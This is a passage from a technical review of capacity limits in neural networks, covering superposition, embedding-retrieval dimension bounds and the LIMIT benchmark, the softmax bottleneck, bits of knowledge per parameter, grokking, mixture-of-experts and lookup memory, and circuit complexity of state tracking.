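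Computing all 500 billion ANDs of a million features at a width near √m does not break this limit, because the two results concern different tasks. Weights that can produce any chosen list of outputs have to record the choice, whereas Hänni and colleagues' layer always computes the same complete set. Their neuron count also excludes the readouts that pick out individual pairs. The lower bound therefore applies to architectures that must be able to compute any chosen list, and a particular function can need a much smaller network.

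*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) derives exact thresholds for how wide the stored vector must be before a network can compute ANDs from it, given m features with random directions, of which k are active at random. Each pair of features has its own readout unit, which adds the readings of the two features and compares the sum with a cut-off. The sum is near 2 if both are active, near 1 if one is, and near 0 if neither is. With a cut-off of 1.5, the expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero once the width exceeds 16 k log m, but 8 k log m is enough for all the outputs to be correct with probability near 1. The thresholds differ because one bad reading affects every pair that contains the feature, so a rare failure can produce many errors at once, which raises the expected number of errors much more than the chance of any error.

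Choosing the best cut-off reduces these widths to 4 k log m and 2 k log m. Pairs with one active feature vastly outnumber pairs with two, so moving the cut-off closer to 2 helps by leaving more room for error in the common case. These multiples hold when k is tiny compared with m. For a million features with ten active, the full formulas give about 2,580, 2,190, 1,520 and 1,370 dimensions, a much narrower range. These figures are also close to the 1,530 dimensions that suffice for reading single features, so the large resource demand of computing every AND comes from the 500 billion readout units, not the stored vector.

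Hänni and colleagues prove that the AND of every pair of features can be read from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights. A probe that finds the AND of two features in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training produced it.

### Trained networks and added width

None of these constructions shows that training finds such an arrangement. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which small networks had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features using only 50 neurons. The first network appeared to do better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and drops the rest. A later study traced this advantage to a linear term added to the target, and the advantage disappeared when the term was removed. In a third study, also without that term, training on squared error produced a network that handled half the features and dropped the others. Training on the fourth power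 of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, produced a shared code in which each feature used five to seven neurons.

Borobia and colleagues found the same contrast across 400 small networks. After training on squared error, even the best linear readout had 19 to 32 times the minimum interference, compared with 1.0002 times after training on the fourth power of the error. The loss function can thus determine whether a network uses the capacity its width allows. In 40 decoder matrices from released models and sparse autoencoders, they found 0.6% to 20% more interference than the minimum. Random matrices of the same shape nearly reach that minimum, so formulas for random directions may be somewhat optimistic about real networks.

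Superposition might also help explain neural scaling laws, the regular decline in a model's loss, or average prediction error, as the model grows. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct sparse features. When superposition was weak, the networks dropped the rarer features, and how fast the loss fell as width increased depended on how common those features were. When superposition was strong, the networks represented every feature, and the loss came mainly from interference. The squared overlap between two features' directions is about 1/d in a network of width d, so the loss was roughly proportional to 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies.

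Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature. The squared overlaps in the models' output matrices roughly followed 1/d. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, and published results for the Chinchilla models imply −0.88 ± 0.06. These results support the account but don't establish it, since both estimates are about two error bars away from the predicted −1. Larger models in these families are also deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate width, and they only expect the loss that depends on depth to behave similarly. Tokens are also a crude substitute for the features inside a model. A better test would change the interference at a fixed width and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

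Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found that even in small networks the 1/d law holds only above a critical width. Below that width, the networks leave some features out entirely, even if all are equally common, and extra width mostly lets them represent more features. Above it, every feature has a direction and extra width reduces interference. The critical width grows in proportion to E log(m/E), where m is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. For 10,000 features with 50 active on average, the critical width is about 265 times a constant of order one. The formula has the same form as the one for the width needed for sparse optimisation, although these networks use a single ReLU step.

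If trained models behave like random codes, the main benefit of a wider layer is that more features can be active at once. Doubling the width from 1,530 to 3,060 lets 20 features be active instead of 10, according to the table's formula for a typical combination. If the number of active features stays at 10, doubling the width instead raises the number of features that can share the layer from a million to about 200 trillion, far more than any network is likely to learn. It also roughly quadruples the number of new features that an architecture can be set to compute, but the number of weights in each layer grows by the same factor.

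Narrowing a layer is a poor way to keep out a particular feature. A narrower layer still has room for a huge number of features, and Guo and colleagues' networks dropped the rarest ones first when their layers were too narrow to hold them all. Narrowing may therefore remove useful knowledge, which is often rare, before it removes the feature a designer wants to exclude. A designer also cannot calculate the width at which a given feature would disappear from a real model, because nobody knows how many features large models have or how many are active at once. Some features may not be single directions, since Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts across several dimensions.

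## Narrow vectors in retrieval and at a language model's output

Document retrieval is easier to analyse than the hidden layers of a large model because its vectors must distinguish a known number of document sets, each of which some query should return. A language model's output layer is similar, with tokens in place of documents. In theory, vectors much narrower than those in use would be enough in both cases. The open questions are how much noise such vectors tolerate and whether training finds them.

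### Counting the sets a query can return

An embedding model turns a text into a single vector, its embedding. A search system built on such a model embeds all its documents in advance. When a query arrives, the system embeds it, takes its inner product with every document vector, and returns the k documents with the highest scores. Only the direction of the query vector affects the ranking, so the system can return a set of documents only if some direction ranks them above all the others. If each embedding were a single number, a query could rank the documents from highest to lowest or from lowest to highest, but no query could return just a document in the middle.

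*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on the vector width d needed to return every possible set of k documents from a collection of n. There are C(n,k) such sets. The bound assumes that all vectors have length 1 and that each relevant document scores at least 2γ higher than each irrelevant one, where the margin γ measures how much noise the ranking tolerates.

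Take two different sets, S and T, and the query vectors u_S and u_T that return them. Some document i belongs to S but not T, and some document j belongs to T but not S. The first query must score i at least 2γ above j, and the second must score j at least 2γ above i. Adding the two conditions gives

(u_S − u_T)·(v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ

where v_i and v_j are the document vectors. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the large ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small ones. Each of the C(n,k) sets needs its own ball, which gives

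d ≥ log C(n,k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

Weller and colleagues consider γ = 0.1 roughly standard for real models. At that value, a million documents require at least 52 dimensions for k = 10 and 3,296 for k = 1,000. Web search mostly uses embeddings with fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096.

The figure for k = 1,000 is misleading, because no vectors, however wide, can achieve that margin. The gap between relevant and irrelevant scores can't exceed the distance between the average relevant vector and the average irrelevant one. For a typical set of k documents from a large collection, that distance is at most about 1/√k, so γ is at most about 1/(2√k). *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the best possible margin. It falls below 0.1 once k exceeds about 25, and for k = 1,000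 it is 0.016. At that margin, the bound for a million documents gives about 1,900 dimensions.

### Vectors that exist and vectors that training finds

Weller and colleagues also tested how many dimensions are needed when the vectors don't have to be computed from text. They gave every document and query its own vector and adjusted these directly by gradient descent, with a query for every pair of documents (k = 2). They added documents until the optimiser could no longer get every query right. For 100 documents the bound is 4 dimensions, but the optimiser needed more than 18. They fitted a cubic curve to results for up to 45 dimensions and extrapolated it to 4,096, which gave a limit of about 250 million documents. They concluded that even the largest embeddings are too narrow to return every pair in a web-scale collection.

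Bangachev and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents if any positive margin is acceptable. One construction assigns each document a different number t and the vector (1, t, t², …, t^(2k)). A query vector then holds the coefficients of a polynomial, and its inner product with a document's vector is the polynomial's value at that document's t. A polynomial of degree 2k can cross zero 2k times, so it can be positive at any k chosen points and negative at all the others. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 doesn't change the signs.

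The smallest width that gets every sign right is called the sign rank. When every set of k documents must be retrievable, the sign rank is exactly 2k + 1, provided there are at least 3k + 1 documents. With a million documents and k = 10, 21 dimensions are therefore enough in principle. But for the construction that achieves this, Bangachev and colleagues guarantee a margin of only about 10^−127, which is far too small to survive rounding in a computer, so the construction is useless in practice.

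A width of order k log(n/k) is enough to get close to the best margin, and no arrangement can do it with less, apart from a constant factor. The proof that this width is enough starts by flipping the sign of every irrelevant document's vector. A query with margin m then exists exactly when every weighted average of the resulting vectors is at least m long. Each of these averages is close to a simple average over a number of documents of order k. A random projection into fewer dimensions roughly preserves the lengths of a limited number of vectors, so it only has to preserve the lengths of the simple averages to guarantee that suitable queries exist. A width of the same form lets sparse optimisation recover k active features out of many, and the proof borrows from the same mathematics.

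This width grows slowly with the size of the collection. For k = 10, going from a million documents to a billion raises it by 60%. It grows much faster with k. For k = 1,000 and a million documents, k log(n/k) is about 6,900, and the width is that number times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that returning every set of 1,000 documents with a good margin takes more dimensions than current models have. But real users ask for only a tiny fraction of those sets, and vectors that have to return fewer sets can have the same margin or a larger one.

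A larger margin lets the system store vectors less precisely and keeps small changes to a document from altering the results. Vectors that return every set of k documents with margin m can also return every set of up to k + 2mk documents, which is about k + √k at the best margin. A model that can return every set of 100 at that margin can also return every set of about 110, without having been built to do so.

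Bangachev and colleagues repeated the direct optimisation for k = 2 with two training objectives. InfoNCE, which Weller's team had used, converts a query's scores into shares that sum to one across all documents, and the loss falls as the relevant documents' shares rise. The sigmoid loss treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question. With InfoNCE, the required width kept rising as the collection grew to 240 documents, consistent with the earlier experiment. With the sigmoid loss, the optimiser succeeded at widths close to the minimum of 5, almost regardless of the number of documents, and reached larger margins than with InfoNCE at the same width.

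So five dimensions are enough to express correct retrieval of two relevant documents out of 100. Robust retrieval, with nearly the best margin, takes about 8 times an unknown constant. Training with InfoNCE took more than 18 dimensions, and training with the sigmoid loss came close to 5. The cubic curve that Weller's team extrapolated to web search therefore reflects a training method rather than a limit on what vectors of a given width can do.

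A plausible reason for the difference is that minimising InfoNCE requires more than correct retrieval. Two relevant documents can't both have a share near one, so the loss is lowest when their scores are equal. Vectors that rank both documents first but score one above the other can have a high loss. The sigmoid loss doesn't require equal scores, and any vectors that make it small enough retrieve perfectly. This can't be the full explanation, because the formula in Weller and colleagues' paper adds the relevant documents' shares together before taking the logarithm, so their scores don't need to be equal. That formula has a different weakness, which is that one high-scoring relevant document is enough to make the loss small.

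### LIMIT: a simple test that text embeddings fail

Real embedding models are more constrained than free vectors because they have to compute each vector from a text. Weller and colleagues built a benchmark called LIMIT to test them on combinations of documents. Each of its 50,000 documents is a short list of things an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing. Exactly two documents are relevant to each query. The relevant pairs all come from the same 46 documents and include nearly all of the 1,035 pairs those documents can form.

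The table gives the scores at each model's full width. Recall@2 is the share of relevant documents that appear in the first two results, and recall@100 is the share that appear in the first hundred.

| Model | Dimensions | Recall@2 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 1.3% | 8.3% |
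| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | several vectors per text | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | roughly one per word | 85.7% | 93.6% |

BM25 is a decades-old method that matches words, so it does well when a query repeats a word from the document. On a small version of LIMIT with only the 46 relevant documents, replacing the words in the documents with synonyms cut BM25's score by 89% and Qwen3's by 39%.

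The width of the vectors can't explain these scores, although the paper presents LIMIT as a demonstration of its theoretical limit. In the paper's own tests, free vectors with 12 dimensions were enough to retrieve every pair of 46 documents. The other 49,954 documents are irrelevant to every query, and keeping them out of the results takes at most one more dimension. Even on the small version, which has only 46 documents, the best embedding model, Promptriever, reached a recall@2 of only 54% with 4,096 dimensions. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro got every answer right when it read all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries together.

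Width does matter to the trained models. Shortening Promptriever's vectors from 4,096 dimensions to 32 reduced its recall@2 on the small version from 54% to 6%, although models that weren't trained to work with shortened vectors would do badly at this anyway. Weller and colleagues also trained an embedding model on similar examples with different attributes, which raised its recall@10 from near zero to only 2.8%. When they trained the same model on the test questions, it reached a recall@2 of 85.5% with 32 dimensions. So the model could produce suitable vectors but didn't learn a general rule for producing them.

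*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) uses LIMIT and other benchmarks to examine the gap between the recall that the geometry of the vectors allows and the recall that trained query encoders achieve. As its title suggests, learning where to place the queries can be hard even when good positions exist. A system can also avoid comparing vectors by generating the identifier of a relevant document. *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (2026) tests models of this kind on LIMIT. According to its title, they overcome limitations of dense retrieval but have trouble with ambiguous identifiers.

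### The softmax bottleneck

A language model's output layer, often called the LM head, makes a similar comparison. It stores a vector of width D for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary and takes the inner product of each stored vector with the model's final activation vector. The resulting V scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. V is usually much larger than D. For example, V might be about 50,000 and D 4,096.

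In 2018, Yang and colleagues pointed out that this limits which probabilities a model can produce, a problem known as the softmax bottleneck. A table of logits with a row for each context and a column for each token has rank at most D, because every row is a weighted sum of the same D rows. Converting the logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a given row, which can raise the rank by at most one. If the table of true log-probabilities has rank higher than D + 1, no setting of the weights reproduces it exactly.

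This limit barely affects which token is most likely, though researchers once considered it serious and proposed output layers that combine several softmaxes to get around it. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that two dimensions are enough to make any token the most likely one and give it the right probability, however large the vocabulary. Their construction places the token vectors around a circle and points the activation vector at the desired token. Lengthening the activation vector raises that token's probability. However, the runners-up are always the token's neighbours on the circle, so the model can't vary them independently.

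This construction also has a tiny margin. With 49,152 tokens evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring tokens differ in score by about eight billionths for an activation vector of length 1. To give one token a probability of 99%, the vector would need to be more than 600 million long. As with the polynomial vectors for retrieval, the result shows that the function can be expressed but gives no reason to expect training to find it.

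### Does the output layer block learning?

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer harms a model mainly during training. After each prediction, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is a list of V numbers, the predicted probabilities minus the observed ones. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight affects the loss, converts this list into D numbers before passing it to the rest of the network. Any part of the list at right angles to the output layer's D columns is lost in this step.

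They measured the missing part in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models and found that it has 95% to 99% of the length of the full gradient. The loss is smaller than these figures suggest, because the missing and surviving parts are at right angles. Their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the full gradient, so the surviving part still has 14% to 31% of the full length. Length is also a crude measure of how useful a gradient is for learning.

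Their main experiment is more direct evidence. They trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each on 11 billion tokens, all with the same six transformer layers of width 4,096. The models differed only in the rank of the output layer, which they limited to between 32 and 4,096 by building the layer from two thinner matrices. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the full training run. Average benchmark scores rose from 42.0 at rank 32 to 50.4 at rank 1,024, but only to 50.8 at rank 4,096.

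A low-rank output layer also restricts the predictions a model can make, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect on learning. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the two effects. In one condition, the output layer made predictions and was updated as usual, and only the gradient passed back to the other layers had reduced rank. In another, the output layer itself had reduced rank.

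Halving the rank of the backward path alone raised the validation loss by 0.0586 (95% confidence interval 0.0167 to 0.1005). This was about a third of the increase from halving the rank of the layer itself, which was 0.1795 (0.1547 to 0.2042). The smaller effect is also less certain, because its interval includes zero without the run that Murugan used to choose learning rates.

Murugan's larger model has 2.26 million parameters, about 900 times fewer than Godey and Artzi's, and was trained on 1.23 million tokens, about 9,000 times fewer. The proportions of the two effects could be quite different in a large model. The test also removes only directions that would otherwise have reached the network, so it can't show whether the directions that never get through would have helped.

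Those directions still help update the output layer itself. When Murugan removed them from these updates in a smaller model, the loss rose by 0.63. He also tried several ways of sending the missing signal to earlier layers, but none reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate. Godey and Artzi tried to fix the problem too, but all their attempts slowed training down.

The researchers also disagree about SpamLang, a toy language in which every sequence repeats a single randomly chosen symbol. A transformer can express the solution easily, but Godey and Artzi found that a model of width 576 failed to learn it with a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols. They took this as evidence for a gradient bottleneck, noting that each symbol appeared about 300 times. Murugan points out that these appearances came from only about five sequences per symbol. He tested a simpler model on a related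 task with 128 appearances per symbol. The model reached 100% accuracy when the appearances came from 128 sequences, but only 27% when they came from two sequences with 64 each. The failure on SpamLang could therefore be due to a shortage of varied data.

More recent evidence favours the bottleneck, but it has the same kind of confound. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, add a second output head that predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier position in the text. The network then also receives gradients that don't pass through the large vocabulary. With this head, models with 1.7 billion parameters and full attention reached the final loss of ordinary models 1.25 times faster, and the head solved SpamLang at every vocabulary size. Blocking the gradient from the new head to the rest of the network removed most of the benefit. Models that read single bytes, whose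 vocabulary is smaller than their width, gained nothing.

These results are what one would expect if the output layer blocks learning, but a useful copying mechanism could produce them without any bottleneck. Blocking the gradient also stops the network from learning representations that help the head decide what to copy. SpamLang is a pure copying task, and copying a single byte is probably less useful than copying a whole word. Repeating Murugan's backward-only test on a model with billions of parameters would be more informative, because that test doesn't change how the model makes predictions.

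## How much knowledge the parameters hold

Width limits how many features a language model can use at once, but most of the model's knowledge is inactive at any given moment. This knowledge is in the weights, unlike the information a recurrent layer retains from its input. Researchers measure the weights' capacity for knowledge in bits per parameter.

### Measuring storage with random data

Ordinary text is a poor test of storage, because a model can predict much of it without having stored it. A model that correctly answers a multiplication problem from its training data might have memorised the answer or might know how to multiply. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random tokens, which have no pattern to learn. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, which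 gives 704 bits for each 64-token sequence. No method can compress random sequences below that on average without information about those particular sequences.

A trained model can supply that information. If it gives a sequence x the probability p(x), a compression method called arithmetic coding can encode x in about −log₂ p(x) bits, so the model has memorised

704 + log₂ p(x) bits

For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half needs 64 bits to encode the sequence, so it has memorised the other 640 bits.

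Morris and colleagues measured how many bits models memorised from training sets of increasing size. The total rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. For models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so models use few of the extra bits for storage.

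For real text, Morris and colleagues separate memorisation from generalisation by comparing the model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text. A sentence that both models predict equally well counts as general knowledge. If the model being studied predicts a particular phone number better than the reference model does, the difference in bits counts as memorised.

### Why the estimates differ

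Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter in models trained on biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Together with the person's pronoun, these facts amount to about 48 bits per person. The wording varied, so the models had to learn the facts and not just the text. The measure counts only these facts, so it leaves out anything else the models stored.

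At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 25.2 billion bits, or 3.15 gigabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The model's weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

A real model probably holds less than 2 bits per parameter, because reaching that capacity took about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a further factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced that loss to a factor of 2.

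Training length also affects measurements on random data. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-token test on a model with 2.2 million parameters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. They also tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. One adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on a frozen network with random weights, because the output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2%. Adding one trainable number to scale the logits raised the amount stored to 3.23 bits per parameter. A low measurement can therefore result from a limit elsewhere in the network.

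The lowest estimate, 0.785 bits per parameter, comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026). Song and Ye trained transformers with roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters to memorise one random label per example. They also used strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both make memorisation harder, so this figure describes their training setup and should not be applied to large language models.

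*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) disputes that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The researchers searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise N random facts, and found that the required width grew only with the logarithm of N. For 49,920 facts, 4,617 parameters were enough, excluding the embedding table, which holds a vector for every entity and relation.

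But that table grew with the number of facts and came to hold 99% of all the parameters. When every parameter is counted, the models for the larger datasets stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. In another test, Basareh and colleagues kept 9,216 facts but reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, which made the table much smaller. The required width then rose from 6 to 45. Counting all the parameters, the models stored about 2.2 bits per parameter with 9,216 entities and 1.8 with 96. The logarithmic law therefore seems mostly to reflect the table's share of the storage, and 2 bits per parameter remains a reasonable rule of thumb for facts.

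### Memorising and generalising

When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text, the amount memorised rose with the size of the training set until it reached the model's capacity, then fell as the set grew further. Predictions on new text got worse as the size of the training set approached that capacity and improved quickly once the set exceeded it. One explanation they offer is that a model without room for every example has to share information between examples, which leads it to learn general patterns. They compared models trained on different amounts of text, so the results don't show that a single model goes through these stages during training.

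Large language models are trained on far more text than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of that text.

A model can generalise before it runs out of room to memorise, though. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The models saw half of all possible problems, and could either memorise the answers or learn a method that also worked on the other half. In grokking, a model first memorises the training answers and only later starts to generalise.

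Song and Ye measured how many passes through the data models of each size took to generalise, and how many they took to memorise an equally large set of random labels. Small models generalised faster than they could memorise, so they showed no grokking even when they had room to memorise all the training answers. With the prime 107, memorising those answers takes about 38,000 bits. A model with about 137,000 parameters could hold nearly three times that, but in at least one of ten runs it generalised no later than it fitted the training set.

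Larger models memorise faster because the same data takes up a smaller share of their capacity. According to a curve that Song and Ye fitted, a model takes about 37 passes through the data to memorise random labels that fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 passes if the labels fill half of it. Above a certain size, models therefore memorise their training data before they learn the general rule, and this delayed generalisation is called grokking. The size at which memorising and generalising took equally long was used to predict where grokking would begin in modular arithmetic with ten different primes. The predictions ranked the primes almost perfectly by the size at which grokking began, but were typically about 48% too high.

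Limiting a model's capacity can encourage general solutions, mainly because it slows memorisation long before it makes memorisation impossible. This works only if the data has a pattern and the model is still large enough to learn it. Song and Ye's smallest models learned neither the general method nor the training answers. If the facts have no pattern, a smaller model stores fewer of them. More varied data is often a better option because it makes memorisation harder without reducing the capacity available for the general solution.

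Limited capacity also doesn't guarantee that training finds the pattern. Basareh and colleagues tested facts with symmetric relations (if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling). When they tuned the hyperparameters thoroughly, these facts needed a narrower model than random ones. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the symmetric facts needed just as much width as random ones, so the models gained nothing from the symmetry.

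The training objective also affects how much a model memorises. Tan and colleagues taught the same adapter three-digit addition either by supervised training on correct answers or by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own successful attempts. At the same accuracy, supervised training stored about three times as much information about the particular examples as GRPO. In a related test, supervised training stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets planted in the data, while GRPO stored none because the model rarely guessed a secret and so was rarely rewarded.

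### Estimating a model's size from the facts it knows

Many developers keep their models' parameter counts secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates them from how many obscure facts a model knows, such as the year a small museum opened. Reasoning can't supply such facts, so the model must have stored them. Li tested 93 models of known size on up to 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score.

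When Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Li's estimates come from a correlation between models' scores and their sizes, although Li presents the method as a consequence of limited storage. At the roughly 9 bits Li allows for a founding year, 1,400 facts take up about 13,000 bits, which a few thousand parameters could hold. The method therefore works only if the unknown model learned from similar data to the models of known size. Refusals also lower the score, so Li treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. The estimate for Claude Opus fell from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li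 attributes to more frequent refusals, not smaller models.

The same data suggests that, at a fixed model size, developers have found it much easier to improve reasoning than to fit in more facts. Among models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points for each month later a model was released. Scores on Li's questions rose by 0.13 points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

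### Adding storage without widening every layer

In an ordinary transformer, every token uses nearly all the weights, so adding weights to store more knowledge increases the computation per token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some feed-forward networks with many alternatives, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Designers can then add parameters without increasing the number used for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than ordinary ones, even though they used 8.8% of their parameters on each token. Some designers also put chosen knowledge in experts that they can later remove.

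Extra experts help more with memory than with reasoning. In *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), adding experts helped models memorise a phone book but did not consistently help them find shortest paths in new graphs. The number of active parameters better predicted performance on the graph task. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) varied total and active parameters under fixed computing budgets. Memorisation improved with total parameters, while reasoning depended on active computation and on having enough training data per parameter.

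*Mixture of Lookup Key-Value Experts* (2025) describes memory layers as an extreme case of this approach, in which each expert is a single vector. There can be millions of experts, and fewer than 0.1% may be active at a time. A lookup table is even simpler, because the tokens themselves determine which entries the model reads.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, tested a lookup table called Engram. It uses the last two or three tokens to find stored vectors, and scales the vectors down when they don't fit the context. They compared two models trained on the same 262 billion tokens, each with 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active. One model used only experts for extra storage. The other had 55 selectable experts instead of 72, and used the freed parameters for a lookup table.

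| Test | Experts only | Experts and lookup | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

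Both models had the same number of parameters and so probably a similar capacity for facts, which may be why the memory table helped factual recall less than reasoning. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain in reasoning to the table reducing how much the early layers have to compute. An ordinary model can take six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person, and a lookup can supply much of that at once. In support of this, they found that activations at layer 5 of the model with the table were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the other model. Because they compared only one model of each kind, the smaller gains could be noise.

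Replacing too many experts with lookup entries made the models worse. In smaller models, prediction error was lowest when the lookup table held 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive on a given token.

A fixed table also gives an ambiguous word like "python" the same entry whether it means the snake or the programming language. *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) stores several vectors per token and uses the context to determine which ones the model reads. In models with about 286 million parameters, this lowered the error on new text to 0.8610 bits per byte, from 0.8633 with a fixed table of the same size. A model with no table and 135 million parameters had an error of 0.8785, so most of the gain came from having a table.

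External retrieval keeps knowledge outside the parameters. A search system finds relevant documents, and the model reads them as part of its input, so developers can add or correct facts without retraining. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with mixture-of-experts, which selects among transformations stored in the model's own weights. The benefit of retrieval is clearest for obscure facts. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval succeeded on less popular facts where models' own memory failed. But the model depends on the search system to find the right document, and the embedding models tested on LIMIT often failed to do this even for very simple queries.

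## Depth, reasoning steps and recurrent memory

Some tasks need little knowledge and little memory but many steps in the right order. A network with a fixed number of layers can take only a limited number of steps before it answers, no matter how wide its layers are or how many facts its weights hold.

### A shell game with five cups

State tracking means working out the current state of something after a sequence of changes. An example is a shell game in which a dealer hides a ball under one of five cups and keeps swapping two cups at a time. The order of the swaps affects where the ball ends up. If the ball starts in position 1, swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2 and then those in positions 2 and 3 moves it to position 3. The same two swaps in the opposite order leave it in position 2.

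Five cups have only 120 arrangements, so seven bits are enough to record the current one, but the number of steps makes the task hard. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Olmo Hybrid* that the same problem arises when a language model reads a program that keeps swapping the values of its variables, or when it follows a chess game in certain notations.

Someone watching the game needs one step per swap, but a computer can work out the final arrangement in far fewer rounds. It can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, all at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on until one rearrangement remains. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the game, and nobody knows a practical way to avoid that.

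### TC0, NC1 and a single pass

Circuit complexity makes this precise. A Boolean circuit passes bits through layers of simple gates, and a complexity class is the set of problems that circuits of a certain kind can solve.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with the same number of layers at every input length. Each gate may take any number of inputs, and some are majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow only as a power of the input length. NC1 limits each gate to two inputs but lets the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input length.

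NC1 contains everything in TC0, because a logarithmic number of layers of small gates can replace a majority gate. It also contains the shell game, because each round of merging needs only a few layers of small gates. Most theorists believe NC1 is strictly larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it.

A transformer that answers in a single pass stays within TC0 if its numerical precision, in bits, is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. It mainly takes weighted averages over many positions, and threshold circuits can add many numbers in a fixed number of layers. A fixed number of transformer layers therefore gives a circuit of fixed depth.

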